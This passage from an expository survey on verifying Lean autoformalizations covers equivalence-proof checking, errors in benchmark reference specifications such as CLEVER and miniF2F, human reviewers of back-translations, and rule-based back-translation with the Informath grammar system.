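For theorem statements, Li and colleagues restrict which proofs count. Each statement has to turn into the other through a chain of four kinds of steps:

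- rearranging the logic, for example by changing the order of the hypotheses
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library
- changing variables, for example by filling in a particular value
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one part of an "and"

None of these steps proves a new fact, so the prover can't discard one statement and prove the other from scratch. A program checks whether the finished proof used the statement it started from.

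This inspection matters when a language model writes the proofs. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 104 pairs of statements that were not equivalent by their definition. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model produced proofs in both directions that Lean accepted, for 43 pairs with one prompt and 45 with the other. The inspection rejected all of them.

### How often a prover succeeds

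| Formal statements compared | Pairs | Equivalence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations and references in ITPEVAL | 322 | 174 (54%) |
| Models' specifications and references in CLEVER, 2025 | 161 | 3 (2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6's specifications and CLEVER's sound references, best of two runs | 80 | 61 (76%) |
| Equivalent Lean theorems, search program without a model | 407 | 266 (65%) |
| Equivalent Lean theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol with inspection | 407 | 330 (81%) |

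Only the last two rows measure the provers alone, because Li and colleagues had already judged those 407 pairs to be equivalent. In the other rows, a failure could also mean the model wrote the wrong statement. The three proofs in the 2025 row came from older models with a ten-minute limit per problem.

Li and colleagues' search program accepted no wrong pairs among 1,303 test pairs, while an earlier program, BEq+, accepted ten. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a candidate matches the reference, but failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence of a mismatch, since even the best method missed 19% of the equivalent pairs. Giving the search program about nine times as much computing time led it to accept at most three more pairs, because many of the missing proofs required it to construct something new.

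These success rates depend on a disputed set of labels. People originally labelled 471 of the 1,303 pairs as faithful. Li and colleagues changed 102 of those labels to "not equivalent", usually after their own programs had failed to match the pair. With the original labels, the search program's success rate on that test falls from 66% to 51%. The original labels recorded whether a candidate was faithful to the English, not whether it was equivalent to the reference, so some of the changes may reflect that difference rather than correct a mistake.

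### Errors in the references

A person wrote each of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications and a colleague reviewed it, but Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of them were arguably wrong. They audited the benchmark using findings from three AI systems they had run on it, which were based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

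In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in how the specification expressed an idea in Lean. The most common kind, with 15 cases, was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". In a constructed example, a function has to return the largest element of a list if the list isn't empty. The reference says

`xs ≠ [] ∧ IsLargest result xs`

The sign ∧ means "and", so this requires every input list to be non-empty. No program can guarantee that, so no program meets the specification. Another 12 references had mistakes in operator precedence, and 21 were based on misreadings of the English.

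Faulty references mostly caused correct specifications to fail. In Claude's first run, 102 of its 161 specifications failed. Claude attributed 66 of these failures to the reference, nine to its own specification, and one to both. It found two defensible readings of the English in 22 cases, and the other four ran out of time. Claude was partly judging its own work, but the other two systems also blamed most of the references that the audit found faulty.

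A false acceptance is more serious, because the model's specification then has the same fault as the reference, but these were rare. The audit found 81 entries with a faulty reference or helper definition, and the three systems together proved equivalence on only five of them. In those cases, the model had repeated the reference's mistake or used the same faulty helper, or the equivalence held only because neither specification could be satisfied.

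The human and model errors were of different kinds, which helps explain this result. When Claude's own specifications were wrong, they usually omitted a condition and seldom misused Lean's notation. A human-written reference can therefore be wrong half the time and still share few errors with the formalizer. That advantage disappears if a model drafts the reference and a person only approves it.

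CLEVER is public, so models may also have been trained on its references. A formalizer that had memorized a faulty reference could reproduce the fault and pass. If this had happened often, the systems would have matched far more than five of the 81 faulty entries. The risk is greater for older collections, whose problems and formal versions have been online for years. Given a famous competition problem, a back-translator might output the memorized original even if the Lean text had changed.

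Other hand-made collections contain errors too. Sun and colleagues found six wrong programs among hand-translated Dafny code. Five had a description that contradicted the precondition, and the sixth was the perfect-square program mentioned earlier. Yousefzadeh and Cao report that the formal and English versions differ for about half of the problems in miniF2F. Researchers were still reporting new errors in miniF2F in 2025, four years after its release.

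A specification can differ from the reference without either being wrong. Sosso and colleagues found 13 entries where the reference was sound but the English also allowed another reading. Across all the mismatches, the usual cause was disagreement about inputs at the edge of the range, such as whether a function has to handle an empty list. When they asked Claude to specify every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it had not matched in its second run, it wrote 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched a reference. A single reference can't represent all the valid readings, so only the person who wrote the requirement can say which one they intended.

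### People who read the back-translation

Many round trips end with a person reading the model's English description. That person may know facts unavailable to any model, such as whether "finds the first odd value" refers to the value or its position.

Even a careful reader approves a hidden error, so the likelihood ratio has the same limit, 1/*h*, for a human judge as for a model. Fluent English may also make readers overconfident, because the sentence shows no sign that part of the formula is missing.

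People also miss errors in plain view. In *STL* (2023), 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether rules written in a temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple game. They tended to say yes, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. In the earlier notation, this bias raises both *a* and *b*. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

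These participants read formulas. An English description might be easier to check, but it can also hide an error that the formula shows. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a human reader is a safe last step, but it doesn't show how often readers of back-translations would miss an error.

Studies of ratings don't answer that question either. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications of 14 functions for clarity and for how well they captured the intended behavior. Their ratings of the system's specifications and the reference specifications did not differ significantly. Nobody had planted errors, so a wrong but plausible specification could have scored well. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) comes closer, with a plan for users to rate translations of temporal specifications into something like natural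 language. High ratings would show that users like the translations, but would not show whether they notice wrong ones.

A better study would give readers descriptions of faulty formulas. Half of the descriptions would show the fault, to measure how often people miss visible errors. The other half would hide it, to measure how readily people approve a formula they can't judge from its description. Some readers could also see the formula, to test whether this helps them or only makes them more confident.

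### A back-translator made of rules

A program can also translate formal text into English by fixed rules, without a language model. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes Informath, which does this for Lean, Rocq and Agda. Informath first converts a statement into Dedukti, a minimal logical language that different proof systems can share. It then uses Grammatical Framework, a tool for writing grammars, to produce sentences in English, French, German or Swedish.

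The grammar has two layers, an abstract syntax and a concrete syntax. The abstract syntax lists the ways of combining ideas, such as combining an adjective with an expression to make a statement. The concrete syntax supplies the words and grammatical forms of each language, such as "is" for one number and "are" for two. In one example, the formal condition `odd a /\ odd c` becomes "a and c are odd".

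Three constructed rules are enough for the running example, `s = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, i`. Square brackets mark where the program inserts the translation of a smaller part.

| Lean text | English |
|---|---|
| `a = b` | [a] is equal to [b] |
| `∑ i ∈ S, t` | the sum of [t] over all i in [S] |
| `Finset.range n` | the set of natural numbers less than [n] |

The program starts with the smallest parts and works outwards. `Finset.range n` becomes "the set of natural numbers less than n", and the sum becomes "the sum of i over all i in the set of natural numbers less than n". The full sentence is:

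*s is equal to the sum of i over all i in the set of natural numbers less than n.*

This shows that n itself is missing, so the judge can reject the formula. A model might instead write the more familiar sum from 1 to n, whereas the program produces the same words for `Finset.range n` in every statement.

For the same reason, the program can't add a clause that the formal text lacks. A grammar for Dafny would translate the incomplete sorting contract as "for all positions i and j of *b* with i less than j, the element at i is at most the element at j", with no mention of the elements of *a*.

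Rule-based back-translation produces less natural sentences than a person would. Ranta quotes other researchers who rejected it partly because its output is "rigid and not natural-language-like", and he calls fluency a research problem. Awkward wording can also lead a judge to reject a correct formula. The correct formula, with `Finset.range (n + 1)`, becomes a sum over the natural numbers less than n + 1. To accept it, the judge has to notice that these are the numbers from 0 to n and that the 0 adds nothing to the sum.

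This may be a good tradeoff, because a check can reject more faithful statements and still give stronger evidence when it accepts one. In the earlier illustrative case, a model's back-translations hide 40% of the errors, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.0. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grammar hides only 5% of the errors, but its awkward prose lowers the share of faithful statements that pass from 90% to 70%. If the judge still misses one visible error in ten, the ratio rises to 4.8.

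The benefit is limited to text comparison, since a more accurate back-translator also helps wrong formulas to pass a formal comparison.

### What fixed rules can hide

A bad translation rule hides the same error every time it is used. For example, a grammar that translates every minus sign as "minus" hides Lean's truncated subtraction whenever a statement subtracts natural numbers, whereas a model's translation might sometimes include it. To avoid this, the grammar needs a separate rule for natural numbers, such as "a minus b, or 0 if b is larger".

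One of Informath's encodings treats all numbers up to the reals as a single type. This makes the English more natural, because mathematicians usually write about numbers that way. But if a converter from Lean merged the natural numbers into that type and kept an ordinary minus sign, the back-translation could no longer distinguish ordinary subtraction from Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, where a - b is 0 if b is larger than a. A program that explains this rule in English could keep the text short by leaving out the explanation whenever a prover shows that b is never larger than a.

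Rules that improve the style can also introduce ambiguity. In Ranta's example, the English puts the condition "for all integers b" at the end of the sentence. That works well there, but consider these two statements, where ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is":

`∀ b, ∃ m, m > b`
`∃ m, ∀ b, m > b`

The first means that every integer has a larger one, which is true, while the second means that a single integer is larger than all of them, which is false. A grammar that always moved "for all" to the end could translate both as "there is an integer m greater than b for all integers b". Grammars in Grammatical Framework also work in reverse, so a program could parse its own sentence and choose a clearer wording if it found two readings.

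A grammar also depends on names. Its dictionary might translate the predicate `odd` as "odd" even if the formalizer had defined `odd` to mean "divisible by 2". The dictionary should therefore contain only library names with known definitions, and the program should unfold everything the formalizer defined. A person must still write down the meaning of predicates without a definition, like those in the Texas statutes.

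Errors in a grammar are easier to find and fix than errors in a model. A person can compare the entry for `Finset.range` with the Lean theorem that i belongs to `Finset.range n` exactly when i < n, and one correction fixes every later translation. But the grammar needs entries for thousands of library names, and a developer may be tempted to have a model draft them. If that model treats `range n` as starting at 1, the entry will be wrong, and the back-translation will hide the same mistake whenever the formalizer makes it. A model that rewrites the finished sentences for fluency can cause the same problem by replacing "less than n" with the range it predicts.
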